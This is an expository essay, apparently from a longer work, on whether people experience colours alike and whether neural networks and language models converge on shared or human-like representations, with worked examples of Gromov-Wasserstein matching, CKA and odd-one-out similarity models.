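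This approach is based on the quality space hypothesis, which Fleming and Shea (2024) describe as the idea that people experience each sensory state in relation to other possible ones, so that red looks more like orange than like green or blue. If this is right, Locke's swap of violets and marigolds may be easier to detect than he thought. A man who saw violets as other people see marigolds ought to find them rather similar in colour to oranges, unless his other colours had also changed places in a way that preserved all the similarities.

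### Ratings of 93 colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues collected ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had some form of red-green colour blindness. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second, then rated how different the circles looked. Those with typical colour vision used a scale from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). The colour-blind participants used a scale from −4 to 4 with no zero, which also has eight steps.

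The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. People with typical vision rated 162 pairs each and colour-blind people rated 81, going through their pairs twice so that the researchers could exclude anyone who answered inconsistently. These were too few ratings to build a table for any one person, so the researchers picked 128 people at random, took 75 ratings from each, and treated the resulting 9,600 ratings, a little over two per pair, as if they came from one observer. To fill the gaps and reduce the noise, they had a computer place the colours as 93 points in space so that the distances between the points fitted the ratings as closely as possible. These distances formed the group's table.

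### Matching without labels

One way to compare two such tables is to correlate them, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their networks. But this pairs Anna's distance between red and green with Ben's, which assumes that his experience of red paint corresponds to hers. It therefore cannot test whether his red might correspond to her green.

Kawakita and colleagues avoided this assumption by using a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. The method takes two tables of distances without any colour names and looks for the matching between their rows that makes the tables agree best. The researchers use the names only afterwards, to see which colours ended up together. The best matching is the one that minimizes

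Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l.

- Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first table.
- D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the second table.
- Γᵢₖ is the extent to which the matching assigns colour i in the first table to colour k in the second, and Γⱼₗ is the same for colours j and l.

The researchers compare Γ to a plan for moving sand. Each colour in the first table starts with a heap containing 1/93 of the sand, and each colour in the second must end up with a heap of the same size. A heap can go to one colour or be divided among several.

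Each term in the sum compares the distance between colours i and j in one table with the distance between colours k and l in the other. The difference is squared, so that large disagreements count for more, then multiplied by Γᵢₖ and Γⱼₗ, so that it counts only if the plan sends i to k and j to l. The sum covers every combination of colours, and a one-to-one matching that preserves every distance gives a total of zero.

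There are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings of 93 colours, too many to try, so the program starts from a random plan and improves it gradually. It can get stuck on a plan that no small change would improve, so the researchers ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the plan with the lowest total. They counted a colour as correctly matched if the largest share of its heap went to the same colour in the other table.

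### Four colours on a square

The method is easier to follow with only four colours. Suppose Anna's ratings put them at the corners of a square, with sides of 1 and diagonals of about 1.4:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| **Yellow** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Green** | 1.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Blue** | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |

Ben's table is identical. There are 24 ways to match her four colours with his, and the correct one gives a total mismatch of zero. But we also get zero if we move every colour one place round the square, so that her red goes with his yellow, her yellow with his green, and so on. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square onto itself, and the eight matchings they produce all fit perfectly.

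The other 16 do not. If we exchange only red and yellow, for example, four of the six distances are wrong by 0.4, which is 0.16 when squared. We count each pair of colours in both orders, so these four errors give eight terms in the sum. Each heap is a quarter of the sand, so each term is multiplied by 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16. The total is 8 × 0.16 × 1/16, or 0.08.

If Ben's experiences were those of Anna moved one place round the square, none of his ratings would reveal it. Now suppose that Anna and Ben both rate red and yellow as only 0.6 apart. Only two matchings still fit: the correct one, and a mirror image that exchanges red with yellow and green with blue. If they also both rate yellow and green as 0.8 apart, the mirror image fails too, because it sets this side against the one between red and blue, which is still 1. Only the correct matching remains. (No flat figure has exactly these distances,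 but the method needs only the table.)

With this lopsided pattern, the method can detect a swap. Suppose red things give Ben the experience that green things give Anna, and vice versa. He will rate red and yellow as 0.8 apart, and yellow and green as 0.6. With the labels on, the correlation between their tables is 0.92, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Without the labels, the method matches Anna's red with Ben's green and her green with his red, with a total difference of zero.

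However, the method is sensitive to noise. For the lopsided pattern, the mirror image has a total of just 0.01. If Ben had the same experiences as Anna but happened to rate yellow and green as 0.95 apart and red and blue as 0.9, the mirror image would fit better than the correct matching, and the method would get all four colours wrong.

### How well the groups matched

For each comparison, Kawakita and colleagues drew 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives the averages, along with the ordinary correlation for one pair of each kind.

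| Groups compared | Best match is the same colour | Same colour is among the five best matches | Correlation, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% | – |

A rate of 51 percent is better than it sounds, because many of the 93 colours are neighbouring shades. The correct colour was nearly always among the five best matches, so the method usually put a colour in the right region even when it missed the exact shade.

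The groups of colour-blind people matched one another at least as well as the typical groups did, so noise is unlikely to explain why they failed to match people with typical vision. The researchers point instead to the reds and greens, which lie close together in the colour-blind table and far apart in the typical one. The two populations did slightly different versions of the task, which may have contributed a little. The correlation of 0.66 was not enough to predict that the matching would fail almost completely. In the researchers' simulations, pairs of tables with correlations of about 0.7 matched anywhere from almost perfectly to no better than chance.

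These results are about groups, so they do not tell Anna much about Ben. In a University of Tokyo press release, the team said "we could not say anything about individual differences". With groups of fewer than 128 people, the matching was not reliably better than chance. The team estimates that each person would have to give at least 4,000 ratings to produce a table good enough to match with someone else's.

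### Do individuals differ?

Earlier researchers who compared Chinese and English speakers found similar patterns in both groups, but also reliable differences between individuals. They warned that similarity judgments could not show whether one person's green was the same as another's. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues have since compared young children with adults. According to the BBC Science Focus article *We finally know whether people see colours differently, scientists say*, they found only subtle differences with age, and little difference between Japanese and Chinese children.

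Random groups can match even if their members vary a good deal, because each group will contain much the same mixture of people. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers (2025) asked individuals to judge the similarity of 58 colours, three at a time. They used each person's answers to build a three-dimensional colour space, then tried to predict answers they had held back. A person's own space predicted these better than other people's spaces did, and better than CIELAB, a standard colour space designed so that distances roughly correspond to the differences people see. The participants fell into two clusters, one with more distinct colour categories and the other with a more continuous range.

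So if Anna belongs to one cluster and Ben to the other, they might rate the distance between a bluish green and a greenish blue quite differently. Pooling the ratings of 128 people would hide this. It is less clear that Anna and Ben would *see* these colours differently. As with the seals and penguins, their ratings may differ because they have different habits of comparison. If Anna pays attention to the boundary between green and blue, she may rate two colours on either side of it as further apart than Ben does, even if each colour looks the same to her as it does to Ben.

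Colour names are a poor guide to differences in how colours look to people. *Individual differences in focal colors and color naming* reports that adjusting colours to allow for differences in how they appeared to each observer did not make the observers agree more about what to call them. If so, Anna and Ben may disagree about whether a scarf is green or blue for reasons that have little to do with how it looks to them.

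Brain scans show a good deal of agreement in how people's brains respond to colour. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people as they looked at reds, greens and yellows, and used shared patterns to predict which colour a person was seeing. Bartels told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that the study cannot show how it feels to see red.

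### The same test on language models

A system that cannot see can still rate how similar colours are. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI language models, to rate the similarity of the same 93 colours. The models received each colour as a HEX code, which specifies how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Pure red, for example, is #FF0000.

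GPT-4's table matched that of people with typical vision for 85 of the 93 colours (91.4 percent). GPT-3.5's matched for 11.8 percent. To check whether GPT-4 could have got its ratings from a simple calculation on the codes, the researchers computed distances in two standard colour spaces. RGB, which uses the amounts of red, green and blue directly, matched the human table for 5.4 percent of the colours, and CIELAB matched it for 4.3 percent. Yet the correlation between CIELAB and the human ratings was 0.71, not far below GPT-4's 0.77. The colour-blind group matched GPT-4 for one colour in 93, as expected by chance. A version of GPT-4 that received patches of colour instead of codes did slightly worse than the text version.

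The comparison with GPT-4 used less noisy tables than the comparisons between groups of people, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. The researchers averaged the ratings of all 426 people with typical vision, so about 16 people had rated each pair, compared with about two in the groups of 128. GPT-4 also rated every pair. Even the four-colour example shows how much a little noise can matter.

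GPT-4 presumably succeeded because of its training, since people have written a great deal about which colours go together and which look alike. Colour may be an unusually favourable case. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* used the same method to compare people's visual judgements of materials with their verbal descriptions. The two patterns matched for broad categories but not for individual items, even though both came from people who could see the materials.

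Newer work has also looked at the internal states of language models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares these states with positions in CIELAB. The agreement is strongest in the early to middle layers and declines towards the output, where the models have to predict words. It is also higher for descriptions that contain a basic colour term. CIELAB could not be matched with the human table without labels, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of a human-like pattern than GPT-4's ratings were. But it suggests that models have some information about colour that does not fully show in their choice of words.

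Models can also get individual colours wrong. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) borrows a board game in which players choose colours to fit a word. People and models both chose green for "asparagus" and red for "fire". But people chose red for "apple" and "blood", while the models chose blue for "apple" and brown for "blood".

### What a unique match rules out

Suppose Anna and Ben each give thousands of similarity ratings, and their tables match in only one way, with her red matching his red and likewise for every other colour. She can then rule out that he has the same experiences arranged differently, because a rearrangement would have produced either a wrong match or a second match that fitted equally well. This assumes that their ratings depend on their experiences in the same way, but it is still more than Locke thought anyone could know.

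But she can't rule out that Ben's experiences come from a different set altogether. A tune played in a higher key has the same intervals between its notes, although every note is different. In the same way, all of Ben's colours might differ from hers while the relations among them stayed the same, and his table would then match hers perfectly.

The researchers have become more careful about saying that two people see the same colours. The 2024 workshop version of *Is my "red" your "red"?* concluded that one typical person's red "is indeed" another's, "from a structural perspective". The 2025 article says only that the two are "relationally equivalent". *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023* assumes that people with the same experiences will have the same similarity relations, but doesn't claim the reverse. A match is therefore necessary for two people to have the same experiences,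 but it isn't sufficient.

Even the weaker assumption, that a mismatch shows that people have different experiences, is open to doubt. If it were true, the typical groups would experience about half the colours differently. It is more likely that their ratings were noisy. Anna's and Ben's tables could also differ because they compare colours in different respects, even if the colours look the same to both. *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* questions whether a method based on introspective judgments of similarity can be fully objective. Kawakita and colleagues mention testing instead whether people can tell two nearly identical colours apart. This depends less on how a person uses a rating scale, and it would have revealed Dalton's colour-blindness much sooner. But it would not help with the case of the tune, because Ben could tell all the same colours apart.

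The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to inferring the same experience from the same structure. He was responding partly to press coverage that had called the study the strongest evidence yet that people have the same experiences of colour. He points out that language models can produce the human pattern, but it doesn't follow that they consciously experience colours. We can perhaps also imagine people who behave exactly as we do but have no experiences.

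This objection is good against the headlines but weaker against the article, which uses the same example. Kawakita and colleagues say they do not claim that language models are conscious, because a matching structure is not enough to show it. The example also leaves open a narrower claim about people. If we already know that Ben experiences colour, the pattern of similarities might still show which experiences he has.

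### Are the relations all there is?

Some philosophers defend this narrower claim by arguing that the quality of an experience consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. On this structuralist view, for something to look red is for it to look very like orange, less like yellow, quite unlike green, and so on. Red has no further inner character that could differ between Anna and Ben while all these relations stayed the same. Structuralists can reply that the comparison with a tune is misleading, because a note has a frequency that we can measure without comparing it with other notes, and an experience of red has nothing equivalent. They would say that changing all of Ben's colours while keeping the relations between them would make no real difference, just as moving the whole universe a metre to the left would make none.

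The square of four colours is awkward for this view. Each corner has the same relations to the rest, with two neighbours and one opposite, so the pattern doesn't determine which corner is red. Yet someone whose colours formed a perfect square would presumably still see four different colours, each with its own look. A structuralist can say that the four colours would differ from one another, but that there would be no fact about which of Ben's corners was the same as Anna's red. This position is consistent, but it is hard to believe while looking at something red.

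They can add that real colours have more relations than these. Kawakita and colleagues suggest including comparisons across the senses, since people sometimes say a piece of music is like a colour. The more relations we include, the less likely a pattern is to fit in two ways. But for some senses, we don't yet know the pattern even roughly. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) points out that we can easily guess that people find red more like orange than blue, but not whether most people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

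Adding relations also makes it easier for people to differ. Allen notes that a difference in one part of a structure changes the relations throughout it. Anna sees red and green as nothing alike, while Ben, who is colour-blind, sees them as almost the same. If the quality of blue consists in its relations to every other colour, then his blue cannot be quite the same as hers, and he would see none of the other colours exactly as she does either. A structuralist might accept this and say that his blue is still very similar to hers, since most of its relations are the same. Sameness of experience would then be a matter of degree, as it is on the overlap view.

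Structuralists have a reply to the case of a person who has spent her whole life in a red room. She has never seen another colour to compare with red, but the quality space hypothesis concerns *possible* states, and she would find orange similar if someone showed it to her. A creature that could only ever see one colour is a harder case. On the structuralist view, nothing makes that colour red rather than blue. Anyone who thinks it must still look some particular way to the creature will think that relations leave something out. Similarity ratings could not settle the matter, because the creature would have no second colour to compare with the first.

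## Do neural networks converge on one common representation?

Nobody can read out Ben's idea of a horse, but researchers can read out the activity inside an artificial neural network, as Laakso and Cottrell did with their small networks for colours. Others have since compared networks with billions of adjustable numbers, and some think that as such networks improve, they all come to represent the world in the same way. If so, perhaps anything that learns enough about horses, including Anna and Ben, ends up with the same idea of a horse.

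### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training data and different goals "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They use "representation" to mean a rule that assigns each input a list of numbers. They picture photographs and sentences as projections of the same real world, so a network that learns from enough of either should recover much the same facts about that world.

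They offered one candidate for this statistical model, a table of the *pointwise mutual information* between every pair of events. Suppose that out of 1,000 moments, 100 include a horse, 50 include a saddle and 40 include both. If horses and saddles were unrelated, we would expect them together in only 5 moments (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05), so they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts. Their pointwise mutual information is the natural logarithm of this ratio, about 2.1.

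Huh and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, certain networks end up with this table. These networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random, and the similarities between their representations come to equal the values in the table, up to an added constant. If every event has exactly one photograph and one description, then two photographs occur together exactly as often as the events they show, and the same is true of two descriptions. A network that learns from either photographs or descriptions will therefore arrive at the same table.

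Real photographs and descriptions don't meet this condition. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out most of what a witness saw, and a photograph can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that two networks' representations will match only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, the representations of language models matched those of vision models more closely when the captions were more detailed.

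The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The training data are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the world outside. For Plato, however, a Form exists whether or not anybody has learned about it, while the common representation would exist only inside the networks. Networks also learn only from particular things, which Plato's philosopher has to turn away from. Even if two networks converged completely, they would have two exactly similar representations, like two coins from one die, rather than a single shared one. The hypothesis is therefore closest to the limiting case of the overlap view, in which private ideas match exactly.

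Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for only a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. These are reasons to expect the range of possible representations to narrow, but not necessarily to a single one.

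### Neighbours and whole tables

Researchers use two main kinds of measure to compare networks. Suppose two networks each represent six animals by a single number, their position on a line:

| | Horse | Donkey | Salmon | Trout | Robin | Finch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| **Network B** | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

One kind of measure compares neighbours. For each animal, we list the k closest others in each network, find the fraction that appear in both lists, and average this fraction over all the animals. In both networks, the horse's nearest neighbour is the donkey, the salmon's is the trout, and the robin's is the finch, so with k = 1 the score is 1, the highest possible.

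The other kind compares the whole table of similarities. The best-known example is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. We subtract the average position (5.5) from each animal's position, then multiply the results for each pair of animals. In network A, the horse is at −4.5 and the donkey at −3.5, so their entry is 15.75. The entry for the horse and the finch is −4.5 × 4.5, or −20.25. When a network has several numbers for each animal, we add up the products. The score is

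CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ are the entries for animals i and j in the two tables, and the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from their scale. Here it is only 0.26, because network A puts the fish between the mammals and the birds, while network B puts the mammals in the middle. Anna and Ben could differ in the same way, if they agreed about which animal is most like a horse but not about whether horses are more like fish or birds.

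Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend towards agreement. For their main results they compared nearest neighbours instead, reasoning that it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That is sensible for many purposes, but a shared model of reality should presumably also cover how very different things relate to each other.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard tasks agreed more with one another about each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. The paper then used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, comparing the neighbours that vision models gave each image with those that language models gave its caption. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was only about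 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Picking neighbours at random would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the networks had something in common. The paper leaves open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

### Comparing scores with shuffled captions

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike even if they have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of values a network uses to represent each item. When width is large compared with the number of items, even two random sets of representations get a high CKA score. The other reason is depth. Networks process their inputs in layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the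 best score. Two networks with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Since more capable networks tend to be wider and deeper, these effects could produce a trend that looks like convergence.

To correct for this, they shuffled the captions, so that a photograph of a horse might go with a caption about a bridge, and recalculated the best score. They did this many times to find a threshold that shuffled captions exceed only about 5 percent of the time. They then rescaled the scores so that this threshold became zero. For example, if the threshold is 0.40, a raw score of 0.55 becomes (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.25, and any raw score of 0.40 or less becomes zero.

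They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same kind of Wikipedia data. It reduced the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the ability of its language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks come to agree about which items are close to which, and they called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because networks whose whole tables matched would also agree about neighbours, but networks can agree about neighbours without their whole tables matching. Since a correlation of 0.45 remains, there may still be some growth in overall similarity, but most of the apparent trend was an artefact.

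### Which items, or how far apart?

The neighbour score ignores distances and CKA depends on them, so the two measures differ in more than whether they are local or global. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tried to separate these differences with a global measure that ignores distances. They linked all the items in each network by the shortest possible set of connections, then counted how many links the two networks had in common. For the six animals, this takes five links:

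- Network A: horse–donkey, donkey–salmon, salmon–trout, trout–robin, robin–finch.
- Network B: salmon–trout, trout–horse, horse–donkey, donkey–robin, robin–finch.

Three links appear in both lists, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this score generally increased with model size, even after correction with shuffled captions. It also had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score. You et al. concluded that networks come to share global structure too.

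The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the shortest set of links always joins each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the set, so the new measure is bound to resemble the old one. In the example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the networks still arrange the three groups differently.

Their results on distances are more informative. They gave each shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. When a 10 percent difference reduced a link's weight to about 39 percent, the scores fell to 35 to 39 percent of their original values. With a test ten times stricter, they fell to 5 or 6 percent. Almost any stricter test would lower the scores, but the tendency for similarity to increase with model size also weakened. So it is better established that networks relate the same items than that they place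 those items at similar distances.

### Untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They also tested untrained versions of 14 of these models. Pairs of untrained networks had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Neighbour scores were also higher for the untrained pairs, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

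The CKA scores may be inflated, because Usama and Chang did not correct them with a shuffled baseline. But with five neighbours and 800 problems, chance would give a neighbour score of less than 0.01, so the untrained networks really were similar. This is presumably because even an untrained network preserves some of the similarities in its input, so that problems with similar wording produce similar activity. Training then makes networks with similar designs less alike. A high score between two language models is therefore not in itself evidence that they have learned the same things about the world, though this doesn't refute the hypothesis that trained networks grow more alike as they improve.

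The trained models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If agreement came from representing reality correctly, they should have been more alike on the problems they got right, as they were in mathematics. The groups of hard and easy problems were about the same size, so width probably can't explain the difference. Usama and Chang also divided each network at the first layer whose activity gave some indication of whether the answer would be right. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models seem to take in a problem in similar ways but then process it differently.

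### Translating without a dictionary

Another way to test for common structure is to try using it to translate between models. Search engines and similar tools turn each text into an embedding, much like the word embeddings that Thompson and colleagues compared across languages. Two models' embeddings of the same sentence usually look unrelated. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to translate one model's embeddings into another's without showing it both models' embeddings of any text.

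This is like matching two people's colours without labels. The translator received a million embeddings from one model and a million from the other, all of different texts. It learned to produce translations that another network could not distinguish from the second model's real embeddings. It also learned to preserve the similarities between texts and to recover the original embedding when translating back. The researchers then gave it embeddings of new texts and checked whether each translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others.

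For models built on different underlying networks, the translator was right between 82 and 100 percent of the time. Without translation, these models' embeddings could not be matched at all, though embeddings from some pairs with the same type of underlying network matched almost perfectly. Width and depth can't produce this result, since random guessing would be right once in 8,192 tries. This is the strongest evidence for a common structure, but it doesn't show that the original distances were the same, because the translator can stretch and bend the space.

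The success also had limits. On medical records, which were very unlike the training texts, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1 to 60 percent. Translations to and from CLIP, which had learned from images as well as text, were right 0 to 72 percent of the time. The training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. They restrict their own version of the hypothesis to networks with the same goal and the same kind of data. The designers of these models all wanted similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings, so we should expect some agreement about which texts are similar.

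### One structure or partial overlap?

The translations are evidence for one common structure, at least among models of ordinary text. Some work on images and words also supports the idea. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models without any paired examples. The resulting classifier put 51.1 percent of images into the correct category out of ten, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

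The scores for Wikipedia images and captions support partial overlap, since most neighbours differ and the distances match even less closely. The language models' differences after the early layers also support this, though those scores are uncorrected.

Most of these tests also compare networks two at a time. As with the five speakers and their gold, each pair can agree without sharing anything common to all of them, so a rising average score doesn't show that networks are approaching a single representation. A 2023 study cited by Huh and colleagues gives better evidence for a common core. It found individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

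The recent tests on images and captions also mostly used language models from 2022 and 2023, whose internal activity anyone can record. It is unclear whether the same trends continue in the strongest current systems.

### Why would networks agree at all?

Measurement artefacts explain much of the growth in CKA, but not the agreement about neighbours that remains after shuffling, or the successful translations. Shared architecture helps explain why language models resemble one another. It doesn't explain well why a vision model and a language model agree, because nothing in an untrained network that receives pixels would make it group photographs the way another network groups their captions.

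Shared training is a better explanation. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, which learned from images paired with their captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. This agreement decreased after CLIP was further trained to classify images. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study that found networks become more alike when their data and tasks overlap.

Research on colour gives some support to the explanation that everyone learns from one world. Huh and colleagues reconstructed the relations between colours from how often they occur together in images. The result was roughly the same as the arrangement from language models, and both resembled the one people perceive. But colour-blind people live in the same world as everyone else and rate the similarity of colours differently. What a learner can detect matters too, and people design cameras to suit human eyes.

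Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but reject the conclusion that this structure belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the methods that produce embeddings, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the data already reflect what people notice. Separating these explanations would require networks that learned from very different sources, such as sensors not designed to suit human perception. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict how an environment will change, but also limits that depend on the networks' architecture.

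Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give a more detailed explanation that would have appealed to Locke. They propose that different networks represent the same pattern of which things have which attributes. Each thing has only a few of the many possible attributes, and a network represents the thing by adding together its representations of those attributes. Two networks may weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances between representations, but things that share many attributes will still be neighbours.

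Their account also includes errors from limited data. If these errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, a word that is 100 times as common should have errors a tenth of the size. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and embedding models did agree more about common words, roughly as predicted. They also argue that greater width can produce real agreement, because a wider network has more room to keep attributes separate. But such agreement should remain after a comparison with shuffled captions, and most of the trend in CKA disappeared in that comparison.

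### Similar to each other, but representing what?

Even a perfect match between two networks wouldn't tell us what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to networks a problem that Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a network enters a certain state whenever it receives a picture of a horse or of a cow in bad light. The state might represent horses, in which case the network is mistaken about the cow, or it might represent anything that is a horse or a badly lit cow, in which case the network is never mistaken. If a second network has a state that occurs on exactly the same occasions, the two will match perfectly, but we still won't know which of these the states represent.

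One answer is that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. Some philosophers think this function comes from evolution, but neural networks have no evolutionary history. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to create an exact duplicate of a man. On the evolutionary view, oddly, the duplicate's states would represent nothing, because he has no evolutionary history either. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that once the duplicate learns from success and failure, his states can begin to represent things. Landau and Keren suggest that a trained network's states could acquire content in the same way. Researchers would then have to trace how the rest of the network uses a state, as well as what causes it, to find out what it represents.

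Networks can share information that they barely use. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one language model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 percent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 percent from always predicting the more common outcome. But when they removed this information from the models' activity, only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the tested answers changed. If what a state represents depends on how the network uses it, it is doubtful that these states represented correctness at all, although they carried some information about it in more than one model.

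Landau and Keren also think the shuffled-caption results show that Fodor's problem matters in practice. The connection seems loose, because shuffling helps identify chance agreement, while the problem about the cow would remain even if the agreement were perfect and nobody doubted it. Their objection is to the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality, and it has much less force against the modest claim that networks trained on similar data come to group things in similar ways.

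## Do machine-learned concepts match the human concepts with the same names?

Networks that resemble one another could still all differ from people. A language model uses the word "horse" as fluently as Anna does, but researchers have to compare the model with people to find out whether it has anything like her concept of a horse. They can compare which items each calls by a given name, how similar each judges those items to be, and the internal states behind those judgments.

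Agreement on one of these doesn't imply agreement on the next. Suppose Anna and a model both call robins and penguins birds, and both deny that seals are. Anna may still find a penguin more like a seal, because both swim, while the model's answers put it closer to the robin. Now suppose the model gives Anna's answer to every question about similarity. It might represent animals much as she does, or it might have memorized a table of answers that other people gave. (This isn't entirely fanciful, since psychologists publish such tables online, where the companies that train models can collect them.)

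### Choosing the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues compared how people and two models judged the similarity of 1,854 everyday objects. They repeatedly gave each model three objects and asked which was least like the other two. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, and GPT-3.5 received short descriptions. Because there are about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, the researchers collected only a sample of 4.7 million choices from each model. They compared these with 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people had made in an earlier study.

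The third object changes what the other two seem to have in common. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together if the third object is a table but perhaps not if it is wine.

To summarize the choices, Du and colleagues gave each object 66 numbers, one for each of 66 dimensions. The similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers. For three objects i, j and k, the probability that i and j stay together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

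e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

Suppose there were only two dimensions, and a horse scored 1.5 on the first and 1 on the second, a dog 1.5 and 0, and a bicycle 0 and 1.5. The similarity of horse and dog is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × 0, or 2.25. For horse and bicycle it is 1.5, and for dog and bicycle 0. The formula then makes the bicycle the odd one out 63 percent of the time, the dog 30 percent and the horse 7 percent. A computer adjusts the scores until they predict the real choices as well as possible.

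The dimensions have no names until someone looks at which objects score highly on each and chooses one. Du and colleagues named theirs this way, and we might call those in the example "animal" and "transport". Of the 66 dimensions for GPT-3.5, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with some dimension from the human choices, as did 42 of Gemini's. This threshold is fairly low, because with a correlation of 0.4, one dimension accounts for only 16 percent of the variation in the other. Two dimensions could therefore both be reasonably named "food" but rank many foods differently.

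The models and the people all had dimensions for animals, food and electronics, but only the people had dimensions for red, white and black. The models had separate dimensions for some narrower groups, such as vegetables, that people seemed to treat simply as food. Predicting people's choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object, while predicting GPT-3.5's took 3 to 8.

People don't always agree with one another in this task either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from their agreement that no method could predict more than about 68 percent of individual choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Predictions from the internal representations of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, fell below this ceiling. But a model that often disagrees with Anna may do so no more often than Ben does, so we need to know whether it also disagrees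 with her when she and Ben agree.

### Does the method of asking matter?

Du and colleagues could compare the judgments with the internal states for two open models. For each model, they computed one table of similarities among 48 of the objects from its choices and another from its internal activity. The two tables correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images. Qwen2-VL's choices resembled people's much more closely than its internal activity did (0.70 against 0.42), while for Llama there was little difference (0.51 against 0.49).

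So a model's judgments can look human when the states that researchers record from it do not. But something inside Qwen2-VL must produce its choices, and Du and colleagues may have recorded the wrong states. They recorded the part of the model that processes images, but the choices also depend on the language part that comes after it.

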